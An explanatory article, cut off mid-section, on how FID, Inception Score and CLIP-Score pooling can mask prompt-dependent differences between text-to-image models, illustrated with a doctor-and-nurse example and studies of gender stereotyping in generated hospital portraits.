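# How FID, Inception Score and CLIP-Score can hide prompt-dependent differences between generative models

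## What it means for two models to differ on some prompts and not on others

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers usually compare two such models with an aggregate score, a single number that summarises a model's outputs over a whole set of prompts or images. Three common scores are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones; the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary; and CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Two models can get nearly the same score and still respond very differently to particular kinds of prompt. Such a prompt-dependent difference appears on only some prompts, so a score computed over the whole set can shrink or cancel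 it.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of five kinds of hospital staff with six openly downloadable models and classified the people in them by hand as men or women. FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, and Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, both depicted every nurse as a woman, but 23% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were men, compared with 100% of Qwen-Image's. A comparison using only the nurse prompts would have missed this difference.

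### One prompt, many possible images

A text-to-image model uses random numbers as it generates, so the same prompt can give a different picture on every run. The model's conditional distribution for a prompt describes how likely each possible picture is. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov et al., 2024) writes this distribution as P(X|T), where T is the prompt and X is the output. Running the model once on the prompt t draws one sample from P(X|T=t). For example, the prompt "a portrait of a surgeon" doesn't specify the surgeon's age or sex, and the conditional distribution describes how often the model generates a surgeon of each age and sex.

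A comparison also needs a prompt set: a list of prompts, each with a weight P(t), which is usually the same for all. Suppose someone picks a prompt from the set at random, generates an image, throws the prompt away and repeats this many times. The resulting heap of images follows the pooled distribution (statisticians say marginal distribution):

P(X) = Σ P(t) · P(X|T=t), summed over all prompts t in the set.

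Two models can have quite different conditional distributions and still look alike when their outputs are pooled across prompts. HiDream-I1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are an example in the hospital portraits. The figures for single jobs below come from Vandewiele and colleagues, and the last row is the unweighted average of those figures, since every job had the same number of images.

| Share of men in the images | HiDream-I1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
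|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 96% | 92% |
| Hospital director | 43% | 85% |
| Paramedic | 93% | 67% |
| Surgeon | 100% | 92% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% |
| All five jobs pooled | 66% | 67% |

Smaller gaps in the opposite direction on paramedics, surgeons and cardiologists almost cancel the 42-point gap on hospital directors. The share of men is a far cruder measure than FID or CLIP-Score, which work on whole images, but it makes this cancellation easy to see.

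How finely one chooses to divide the prompts can affect the difference one finds between two models. The 23% for FLUX.1-dev's surgeons pools five wordings with 100 images each. When the prompt asked for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon, 67% of the images showed men, and when it asked for a "beautiful" one, 5% did. Qwen-Image drew only men under all five wordings. The two models are therefore 33 percentage points apart on corporate surgeons and 95 apart on beautiful ones, and a single prompt category (a group of prompts that share a subject or a demand) for all surgeons would hide that variation.

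*Naïve PAINE* (2026) generated 20 images per prompt with each of several models and gave every image an estimated human preference score. The mean score varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and the prompt influenced the scores more than the model did. An aggregate score therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the set.

Measures of variety have the same problem. Jalali and colleagues compare two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird, both made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In one set, the prompts are similar and the breeds vary. In the other, the prompts ask for many different scenes, and the same dog and bird appear in them. Measures that ignore the prompts give the second set a higher diversity score, although its variety came from the prompts.

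### Embeddings and the two networks that produce them

All three scores pass each image through a pretrained neural network and use its output, rather than comparing images pixel by pixel. FID and CLIP-Score use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text so that similar items lie close together. Which items count as similar depends on what the network was trained to do.

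FID and the Inception Score both use Inception, an image classifier that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) built for the ImageNet challenge in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. The challenge is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The network reduces an image of 299 by 299 pixels to 2,048 numbers, then turns those into a probability for each class. FID uses the 2,048 numbers, and the Inception Score uses the class probabilities.

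*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts only three classes of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. There are no classes for doctors or nurses, or for men or women as such, and training did not directly reward the network for telling a male surgeon from a female one. The network's 2,048 numbers may still carry some of that information, because people also appear in photographs from other classes. Yang and colleagues found at least one face in 17% of all the images, and in more than 90% of the images in some classes, such as volleyball and military uniform.

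CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions. Images and text therefore share one embedding space, where one can directly measure how close an image is to a sentence. Captions mention people and their jobs in a way that ImageNet's labels do not, so CLIP embeddings probably contain more information about both than embeddings from a network trained on those labels. OpenAI has not published the training data, so it is hard to say how much more.

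If two images get the same embedding, no metric computed from the embeddings can distinguish them, so a prompt-dependent difference can be lost even before any averaging.

### Differences in quality and differences in content

Two models can differ in quality, with one doing better on some prompts and worse on others. For example, it may spell the words on a shop sign correctly but miscount the apples in a bowl. Models can also differ in content, producing equally good pictures that show different things. A score designed to measure quality can work properly without detecting a difference in content.

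*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) found differences in quality among four commercial systems. Each system generated one image for each of 48 demanding prompts. One language model wrote a weighted checklist for every image, and a different one scored the image against it from 0 to 100. Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 had similar averages, at 65.7 and 63.3. Both often garbled written text, but Ideogram in particular left out things requested in the prompt.

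FLUX.2 was well ahead of both, at 82.3. Yet for a prompt about a mailbox in the shape of a car, Hunyuan generated a car-shaped mailbox, while FLUX.2 generated an ordinary mailbox on wheels, which scored 50 points. One image per prompt is weak evidence, because a second run might have come out differently. But Abdoli and colleagues note that the prompt collections DrawBench and PartiPrompts had already shown that model rankings change depending on which category one emphasises. A ranking reversal occurs when one model scores higher on one prompt category and the other model scores higher on another.

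Two models can differ in the content of their pictures. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026), which presents a method for finding such differences, gives a hypothetical example in which one model draws a woman and the other draws a man whenever the prompt contains the word "person". A judge who saw one picture from each model would have no reason to call either worse, because both show a person and both may be sharp and realistic. But anyone who used the models for a month would notice the difference.

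Real models come fairly close to this. In September 2025, a public leaderboard based on users' votes rated FLUX.1-dev 1044 and Qwen-Image 1068. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer Qwen-Image about 53 times in 100. The votes were on images other than the hospital portraits, so they don't show that people liked the two sets of surgeons equally. Still, two models with similar general appeal differed by 77 percentage points in how often they depicted a surgeon as a man. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* also reports differences among three other systems, based on 400 images of American hospital executives from each. Men made up 86.5% of the executives from DALL-E, 69.5% from Midjourney and 50.3% from Imagen.

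Checking whether images match the prompt can miss differences between models, because a prompt that leaves a detail open can be matched by many different images. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured prompt match and stereotyping separately. Its prompts describe a person in a scene without naming the attribute that a stereotype would supply, and a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) rated how stereotypical each image was, from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images and also had the highest stereotype score of the four models, 3.49. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in only 77.9% of its images and scored 3.22. The prompt-match rates show that GPT Image 2 is much better at following instructions, but they don't show what kind of person it depicts when the prompt leaves that open.

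Adding one word to a prompt can turn an acceptable choice of content into an error. For "a mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man, which is a legitimate reading of the prompt. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every image that Dai and colleagues sampled. They found the same tendency more widely. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's images followed the stereotype when the prompt left the attribute open, the model drew the requested attribute for 97% of requests that named the stereotypical one and 54% of requests that named the opposite. These scenes are not typical, because Dai and colleagues kept only those where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, 1,831 out of 4,705. But the gap between the two kinds of request also grew with the strength of the default in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes. Someone who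 cares only about quality therefore has a reason to look at content too, because what a model draws when the prompt leaves an attribute open gives a hint of which explicit requests it will get wrong.

### A doctor and a nurse

The smallest useful example has two equally weighted prompts, "a doctor" and "a nurse". Every image is sharp and shows the right job. The reference set, the real images used for comparison with the generated ones, has as many women as men in each job.

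| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | always a man | always a woman | half men, half women |
| "a nurse" | always a woman | always a man | half men, half women |

The two models differ only in content. For each of these two prompts, one model draws only men and the other only women, so no doctor or nurse from model A could have come from model B. When the images from both prompts are pooled, however, each model draws half men and half women, the same split as in the reference set.

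How much of the difference between the models remains after pooling depends on what the images show. If they are plain headshots that don't indicate the job, the two pooled distributions can be identical, and only the discarded prompts would distinguish the models. If the clothing shows the job, the pooled images still differ: model A's set contains male doctors and female nurses, and model B's contains female doctors and male nurses. A score can detect this difference if the embedding encodes both job and sex and the formula is sensitive to how they combine.

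The symmetry is artificial. All six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew every nurse as a woman, so none behaved like model B. FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image differ on surgeons but not on nurses, so pooling the prompts weakens the difference without cancelling it.

### Why single numbers became usual

The habit began with models that took no written prompts. In 2016 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that GANs have no objective function, meaning a single quantity that training minimizes and that could be used to compare models. People could judge the images instead, but their verdicts depended on how the task was set up and how motivated they were. When annotators received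 feedback on their mistakes, they became better at spotting flaws, and the results changed drastically. Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed the Inception Score, which replaces annotators with a classifier that anyone can download and needs a large sample of images (they suggest 50,000).

A model that takes no prompts has only one distribution of outputs, so a summary of all its images cannot hide differences between prompts. Jalali and colleagues note that most measures for generative models were developed for this setting. Researchers later applied them to models that do take prompts.

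These scores appealed to researchers partly because they needed few resources and partly because they made it possible to compare papers. FID has since displaced the Inception Score, and *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) calls it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation. The paper lists many known faults in FID but observes that it still dominates, partly because a decade of comparable results exists. A new measure, however good, starts without past results for comparison.

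A single number also gives a ranking. According to Dufour and colleagues, a shift of half a unit in FID is enough to reorder a leaderboard. Scores for twenty prompt categories may not rank the models at all if each model wins some of them, which is awkward for a paper whose central claim is that its model is the best. But FID is computed over a whole set of images, typically 50,000 generated ones, so a single picture has no FID. Readers also can't tell from the published figure alone which prompts raised or lowered it.

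## Computing FID and Inception Score, and where the prompt is lost

A reader who had all the images behind a published score would learn little more about how the results depend on the prompt, because the formulas for FID and the Inception Score do not include the prompts. Each calculation reduces the pooled images to one number. Pooling discards the prompts. Later steps discard other details, and would do so even if the model took no prompts.

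### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues reasoned that an image of a recognisable object should get a confident label from the classifier. In their formula, p(y|x) is the list of probabilities that Inception gives to each class y for an image x. Inception puts almost all the probability on "goldfish" for a clear photograph of a goldfish, but spreads it over many classes for a blurred image. Averaging these lists over all the generated images gives p(y), the share of each class in the whole set.

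The score compares each image's list with the average list:

Inception Score = exp( average over all images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same:

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) = Σ p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p(y) ), summed over all classes y.

An image contributes a lot if the classifier is confident about it and its class is rare in the set. The average divergence equals the entropy of p(y) minus the average entropy of p(y|x), where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The score therefore rises when the set covers more classes and falls when the classifier is unsure about individual images.

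Salimans and colleagues took the exponential to make the values easier to compare. It also lets the score be read as a number of classes. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images spread evenly over k classes, the score is exactly k. The score can therefore range from 1 to 1,000. Real photographs score well below 1,000, presumably because the classifier is often unsure about them too. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) reports a score of about 331 for sets of 10,000 to 50,000 real ImageNet photographs.

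Some evidence suggested that the Inception Score tracked realism. Salimans and colleagues asked online workers to tell real images from generated ones, and the workers were right 78.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the best Inception Scores, accuracy fell to 71.4%. Even so, the researchers recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for models trained in some other way, because training a model directly to raise it would produce adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels confidently although they don't show the object.

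Inception Score measures variety only between classes, as *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) points out. A model that produces the same picture every time for each of the 1,000 classes could get a perfect score of 1,000. The formula also doesn't use real images, so it can't show whether the generated images resemble any particular set of real ones.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

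Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* because the Inception Score doesn't use real images. Their paper was mainly about a way of training GANs, and they needed a better measure of whether it worked. They started from the principle that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Nobody can check every function, so they applied the idea to Inception's embeddings and kept only the mean and the covariance, "for practical reasons". They then treated the embeddings as Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance and so adds the least further structure.

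To compute FID, one passes the reference images through the Inception network and records their embeddings. Heusel and colleagues used a model's whole training set as the reference. One then does the same with the generated images. Each set now has a mean μ, which is a list of 2,048 averages, and a covariance matrix Σ, a table with 2,048 rows and columns that gives the variance of each number and the degree to which each pair of numbers varies together. With r for the reference set and g for the generated set, the formula is:

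FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two averages across the 2,048 numbers. It is large if the generated images differ from the real ones on average, for example by showing simpler scenes.

The second term compares the spread of the two sets. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so Tr(Σ) is the total variance of a set. If the embedding had only one number, the term would reduce to (σ_r − σ_g)², the squared difference between the two standard deviations. With more numbers, it also depends on how they vary together. For example, two clouds of points with the same centre and total variance have a nonzero FID if they are stretched along different diagonals.

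In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) interpret FID as the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to move one Gaussian cloud onto the other. The published number is therefore already a squared distance.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces. They added noise, blurred them, pasted black rectangles over them, swirled them or mixed in unrelated ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved the wrong way.

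Researchers who apply FID to text-to-image models often take the reference images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They prompt the model with the captions and compare the generated images with the photographs. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) does this with 5,000 captions. Each generated image therefore has a real counterpart with the same caption, but FID does not use this pairing.

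### Working out the doctor and nurse example

In the two-prompt example from the previous section, model A draws only male doctors and female nurses, and model B does the reverse. We can work through this example by hand. Suppose an image's embedding is two numbers. The first is +1 for a doctor and −1 for a nurse, and the second is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Every embedding is then at one of the four corners of a square.

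| | Model A | Model B | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners in use (job, sex) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | all four |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Variance of job and of sex | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Covariance of job with sex | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| FID from the reference set | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Inception Score (job labels only) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

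All the means are zero, so the first term of FID is zero. The variances are also equal, and only the covariance of job with sex differs, which changes the shape of the cloud of images. Model A's images lie on one diagonal of the square, and model B's lie on the other. Each model's covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, which are the variances along and across the diagonal its images lie on. The reference set's covariance matrix is the identity, so its variance is 1 in every direction.

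Model A's covariance matrix and the reference's both have a trace of 2. The reference matrix is the identity, so the product of the two is model A's matrix, whose square root has eigenvalues √2 and 0. FID is therefore 2 + 2 − 2√2, or about 1.17. Model B's matrix has the same eigenvalues, so its FID is the same. When the two models are compared with each other, the product of their covariance matrices is zero and the distance is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. This is more than three times the distance of either model from the reference, even though their FID scores are identical.

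Suppose the Inception Score uses an ideal classifier that labels only the job and gives the correct one a probability of 1. Its average prediction over each set is half doctor and half nurse. The divergence between each image's prediction and that average is log 2, so both models and the reference set score 2. If the classifier gave the correct job a probability of only 90%, all three scores would fall to about 1.44. A classifier with a class for each combination of job and sex wouldn't separate the models either, because it would give the reference set a score of 4 but both models a score of 2.

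### The same images under different prompts

In this example, a direct comparison of the embeddings finds a difference between the models. With the plain headshots mentioned earlier, which don't show the job, all the distances would be zero.

The headshots are one case of a more general problem. Swapping any model's images between two equally weighted prompts, so that "a doctor" gives nurses and "a nurse" gives doctors, leaves the pooled images exactly the same. Neither FID nor the Inception Score changes, even though any user would call the new model broken. In the headshot example, model B is model A after such a swap.

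The number of models with the same pooled scores grows quickly with the number of prompts. Ten groups of images can be assigned to ten equally weighted prompts in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same scores. A model that drew at random from the pooled distribution, whatever the prompt, would also get those scores, apart from sampling noise. Swapping the images for two prompts can change the scores only if the prompts have different weights. With 70% doctor prompts and 30% nurse prompts, a model that swapped them would produce 30% doctors instead of 70%. CLIP-Score could detect the swap even with equal weights, because it compares each image with its own prompt.

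The covariance matrix shows how the prompt disappears from FID. If μ_t and Σ_t are the mean and covariance of the images for a single prompt t, the pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

Σ = (average of Σ_t over the prompts) + (covariance of the means μ_t)

The first part is variety within prompts, and the second is variety between them. FID uses only their sum. In the reference set of the doctor and nurse example, sex varies within each prompt and job varies between prompts. Model A has no variety within prompts, because it draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman. If it instead ignored the prompt and drew male doctors and female nurses at random, all of its variety would be within prompts. The sum, and therefore FID, would be the same in both cases.

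Variety within prompts and pooled variety can move in opposite directions. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested DiT, which generates images from an ImageNet class instead of a sentence. They compared weak and strong guidance, a setting that makes images fit their class more closely, and measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Strong guidance made the images within a class less varied, yet the Vendi Score for all the classes together rose with almost every embedding network they tried. Someone who looked only at the pooled score would have concluded that guidance adds variety.

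### Noise that scores better than photographs

After pooling, FID discards more information by reducing the embeddings to a mean and a covariance. For 50,000 images, this reduces about 102 million numbers to about 2.1 million. The embeddings are not Gaussian. If they were, the mean and covariance would describe their distribution completely, apart from sampling error. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) projected embeddings of real images onto 1,000 random directions and ran a standard normality test on each projection. For ImageNet photographs, the average p-value was around 10⁻⁵⁸ with Inception embeddings and 0.09 with CLIP embeddings, compared with about 0.5 for perfectly Gaussian data. CLIP embeddings are thus much closer to Gaussian than Inception embeddings, but still not fully Gaussian.

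FID cannot detect differences that don't change the mean or covariance. Vashist and colleagues illustrate this with two different sets of five points, each forming a pentagon. The sets have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same effect with images. Chen started from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels step by step until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs that Chen had held out from the reference set got 58.6. In a repetition with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the noise got 31.1 and the real images 76.0. (The figures for real photographs are so high because small samples inflate FID,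 which a later section takes up.)

The noise had an advantage over the photographs because Chen fitted it to the same sample that the score used as its reference, which isn't done with an ordinary model. A fairer test by Chen draws artificial embeddings from a fixed distribution with two separate clusters, built to have the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real images. With 25,000 embeddings per set, the artificial embeddings got an FID of 2.00 and real ones got 1.99, so FID couldn't distinguish the two sets.

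Changing the formula would not help if the new one still used only means and covariances. Chen proves this for every such score that is zero when the means and covariances agree. For any distribution P with a finite, non-zero covariance, there is a different distribution Q with the same mean and covariance, so the score between P and Q is zero. If P is not Gaussian, Q can be the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. If P is Gaussian, Q can be a finite set of points, each one standard deviation from the mean along every main axis of P, in one direction or the other. The four corners in the doctor and nurse example are such a Q. They have an FID of zero from a round Gaussian cloud, even though most points in that cloud would represent people somewhere between doctor and nurse and between man and woman.

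Chen's remedy, ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), measures similarity among the real images and among the generated images, instead of reducing the embeddings to a mean and a covariance. It uses three measures of similarity. For each, it calculates one statistic from a weighted sum of the two similarities and another from their difference, then combines the six statistics into a score. To judge whether the score is unusually large, one shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recomputes it each time. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than the score from any of 499 shuffles. The held-out photographs scored 0.86, which about a third of the shuffles equalled or exceeded.

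This loss of distributional detail is separate from the loss of the prompt. ZID can tell noise from photographs, but it also starts from pooled embeddings, so the model with swapped prompts would get the same ZID score as the original. A version of the Fréchet distance that keeps the prompts, such as those in a later section, can still miss any difference that leaves its means and covariances unchanged. Finding out whether two models respond differently to particular prompts requires a metric that keeps the prompts, and a more sensitive test on the pooled images doesn't meet that requirement.

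### A distance without a direction

The final step of FID turns two means and two covariance matrices into one distance from the reference. Models A and B have the same distance but lie on different sides of the reference set. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so if two models both have an FID of F from the reference, their FID from each other can be anything from 0 to 4F. Two models tied at 10, for example, can have a mutual FID of up to 40. Models A and B have a mutual FID of 4, close to their limit of about 4.7.

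Anyone who has images from both models can therefore do a quick check by computing FID between the two generated sets, without the reference set. If the value is larger than sampling error explains, the tie hides a difference. A small value is less informative, because swapping images between prompts, or any other change that preserves the mean and covariance, would not affect it.

A distance such as FID also doesn't show what kind of fault a model has. Vashist and colleagues describe one model that covers the full range of real images but adds many unrealistic ones, and another whose images are all realistic but cover only part of the range. FID rates both as worse than a model without these faults. They propose reporting two numbers instead, one based on the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and the other on the distance from each real image to the nearest generated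 one.

ZID includes a sign for the same purpose. Chen applied it to DiT at four guidance strengths, on six ImageNet classes. FID was lowest at the second-weakest setting and rose on either side. The sign showed that the images were too spread out at the weakest setting and not varied enough at the other three, including the one with the best FID. With small samples, FID can improve as variety shrinks. In another of Chen's tests, with only 200 embeddings per set, ranking by FID identified the more severe loss of variety in only 27 of 100 pairs, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

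Part of the lost information is still available just before the last step. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from different directions in the embedding space, which add up to the total. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, with COCO photographs and got an FID of 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. To interpret this direction, they used CLIP to sort photographs by concepts such as brightness or clutter and checked which concepts aligned with it. It ran mainly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the model's images lay further towards the simple end than the photographs.

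Stable Diffusion makes an image by removing noise in steps. More steps improve the images according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, but they make FID on COCO worse. Lee and Kim found that about two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the same direction for simple composition. FID got worse largely because the pictures became simpler than the reference photographs, which is a difference in content more than in quality. However, Lee and Kim's method starts from the pooled means and covariances, so the breakdown can't be used to identify which captions led to the simpler pictures.

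### Dependence on ImageNet classes

The choice of embedding network can matter as much as the formula. In the doctor and nurse example, suppose the network coded a person's sex only a tenth as strongly as the job. Each model's FID from the reference would drop from 1.17 to 0.02, and the FID between the two models would drop from 4 to 0.04. The models would differ as much as before, but the difference would be easy to mistake for noise.

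Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined what Inception's embeddings emphasise. Inception computes its ImageNet class scores from the embedding's 2,048 numbers in one simple step, so the numbers largely describe what helps to tell those classes apart. The researchers added one more portrait to a set of 49,999 generated ones and calculated which parts of it most influenced FID. These parts were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the influential parts matched whatever class the network found instead, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

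The researchers then lowered FID without changing any images. From 250,000 portraits generated by StyleGAN2, they selected 50,000 so that the set's Inception embeddings matched those of real portraits as closely as possible. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major improvement, but the selected portraits didn't look obviously better. When they recomputed the distance with CLIP embeddings, it fell by only 4%. On photographs of places, the same method cut FID by 72% and the CLIP-based distance by 11%.

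This can also hide a difference in quality between two models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, which was trained using a network already trained to classify ImageNet images. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2 scored significantly better when the distance was computed with CLIP features.

Stein and colleagues checked FID against human judgement on a larger scale. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who judged whether images were real or generated. The study covered 41 models trained on four image datasets. On three of the four, people found it hardest to tell real images from those made by diffusion models, which, like Stable Diffusion, start from noise and remove it step by step. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. Except on CIFAR-10, no common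 measure computed from Inception embeddings correlated strongly with the human results.

They recommended keeping the Fréchet distance but replacing the network with DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels. With DINOv2, the distance agreed much better with the participants' judgments. For any given network, the Fréchet distance and a kernel-based alternative ranked the models almost identically, so in this comparison the network mattered far more than the formula. Betzalel and colleagues had earlier recommended CLIP as the network and advised against using the Inception Score at all.

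Later papers often report several of these measures. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), for example, reports FID, the Inception Score and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings. Other common choices are KID and CMMD, which *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists as alternatives that don't assume Gaussian embeddings. Both use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. They add up the average similarity within each of the two sets and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. KID uses Inception embeddings and CMMD uses CLIP embeddings. KID can also miss differences between images, as it was practically zero for both Chen's noise images and the held-out photographs.

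Changing the network or the kernel doesn't restore the link between images and prompts, because all these measures still compare one pooled set with another. The newer networks also introduce problems of their own. According to *GPIC* (2026), the size of a DINOv2 distance depends on the version of the network, so figures from two papers may not be comparable. A model may also have been built on the network used to evaluate it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* tested its method on SeFi-Image, a model that generates images in a space derived from DINOv2. On COCO captions, the new method did better than SeFi-Image's standard procedure on the DINOv2 distance but worse on CMMD, which is the more independent measure here.

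## Computing CLIP-Score, and what its average leaves out

CLIP-Score compares each image with the prompt that produced it, whereas FID and the Inception Score ignore the prompts. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) originally proposed it for grading machine-written captions of photographs. Most earlier measures compared such captions with human-written ones, but CLIP-Score uses CLIP's shared embedding space to compare a caption with the photograph itself. It agreed with experts' grades of captions better than older measures that relied on four or five human captions per photograph. Researchers now also use it to grade images against a fixed text.

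### From a prompt and an image to one number

CLIP's text network turns the prompt into an embedding c, and its image network turns the image into an embedding v. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, each is a list of 512 numbers. One then takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values become zero, and a constant w scales the result:

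CLIP-Score(c, v) = w · max( cos(c, v), 0 )

A model's aggregate score is the plain average over all its pairs of prompt and image.

Papers use different values of w. Hessel and colleagues chose 2.5 so that most scores would fall between 0 and 1, because the cosines they saw ran from about 0 to 0.4. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) still uses this value. Other papers, including *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025), set w to 100. A cosine of 0.30 therefore gives a score of 0.75 when w is 2.5 and 30 when w is 100. It gives 75 if a paper uses 2.5 and then reports percentages, as *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) appears to do, since its averages are around 70.

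Dividing by the scaling factor makes such figures comparable only if the papers also used the same version of CLIP and the same wording. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, which slightly improved the results. *LogicVal* (2026) uses Long-CLIP because its prompts are too long for standard CLIP.

CLIP-Score compares each image with its own prompt, so it can detect the swapped prompts that FID and the Inception Score miss. Hessel and colleagues ran a similar test on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one noun phrase changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". CLIP-Score was higher for the correct caption 87.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It makes mistakes on single images, but a model that systematically confused two subjects would probably get a visibly lower average.

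### Gaps that cancel in the average

Suppose the prompts fall into categories that don't overlap, and every prompt gets the same number of images. If p_k is the share of prompts in category k, the gap between models A and B is

S_A − S_B = Σ p_k · (S_A,k − S_B,k), summed over all categories k.

Each category contributes its share multiplied by its own gap. In this invented example, with w = 100, the contributions add up to zero:

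| Category | Share of prompts | Model A | Model B | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 50% | 31.0 | 30.0 | +1.0 | +0.500 |
| Street scenes | 48% | 29.6 | 30.5 | −0.9 | −0.432 |
| Written text | 2% | 25.0 | 28.4 | −3.4 | −0.068 |
| All prompts | 100% | 30.2 | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |

Model A's lead on animals cancels its deficits elsewhere. Its largest deficit, on written text, barely affects its average because few prompts ask for text. Closing that deficit would raise the average by less than 0.07.

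Whoever assembles the prompt set chooses each category's share. If there are two categories, and model A leads by g₁ in the first while model B leads by g₂ in the second, their averages tie when the first category's share is g₂ / (g₁ + g₂). Model A wins if that share is any larger and model B wins if it is any smaller, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Hu and colleagues found such ranking reversals in real models with prompts about cars and dogs.

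CLIP-Score is computed for each image-prompt pair and then averaged, so anyone who kept the individual scores can regroup them by prompt category without generating more images. Regrouping can show differences between categories that the overall average hides, but not differences that the individual scores don't capture.

### Details that the prompt leaves open

In the doctor and nurse example, model A draws only male doctors and female nurses, and model B draws only female doctors and male nurses. Neither prompt mentions sex, so an ideal measure of how well an image matches its text would give both models the same score. Equal scores would be fair as a measure of quality, but they would hide the difference in content.

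*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose pictures of male and female doctors truly match "doctor" equally well, and a scorer's average error is at most α for each sex. Then a model's average score is within α of the true value whatever mix of men and women it draws. Two models' average scores can therefore differ by at most 2α, so the average can reveal less about the mix as the scorer becomes more accurate.

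Real CLIP embeddings are less neutral. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and compared each one with the words "doctor" and "nurse". Men scored higher for "doctor" and women for "nurse". Image quality can't explain this, because the same photographs were compared with both words. The table applies the study's averages to the example, assuming each generated image scores like a typical photograph of a medical worker of the same sex.

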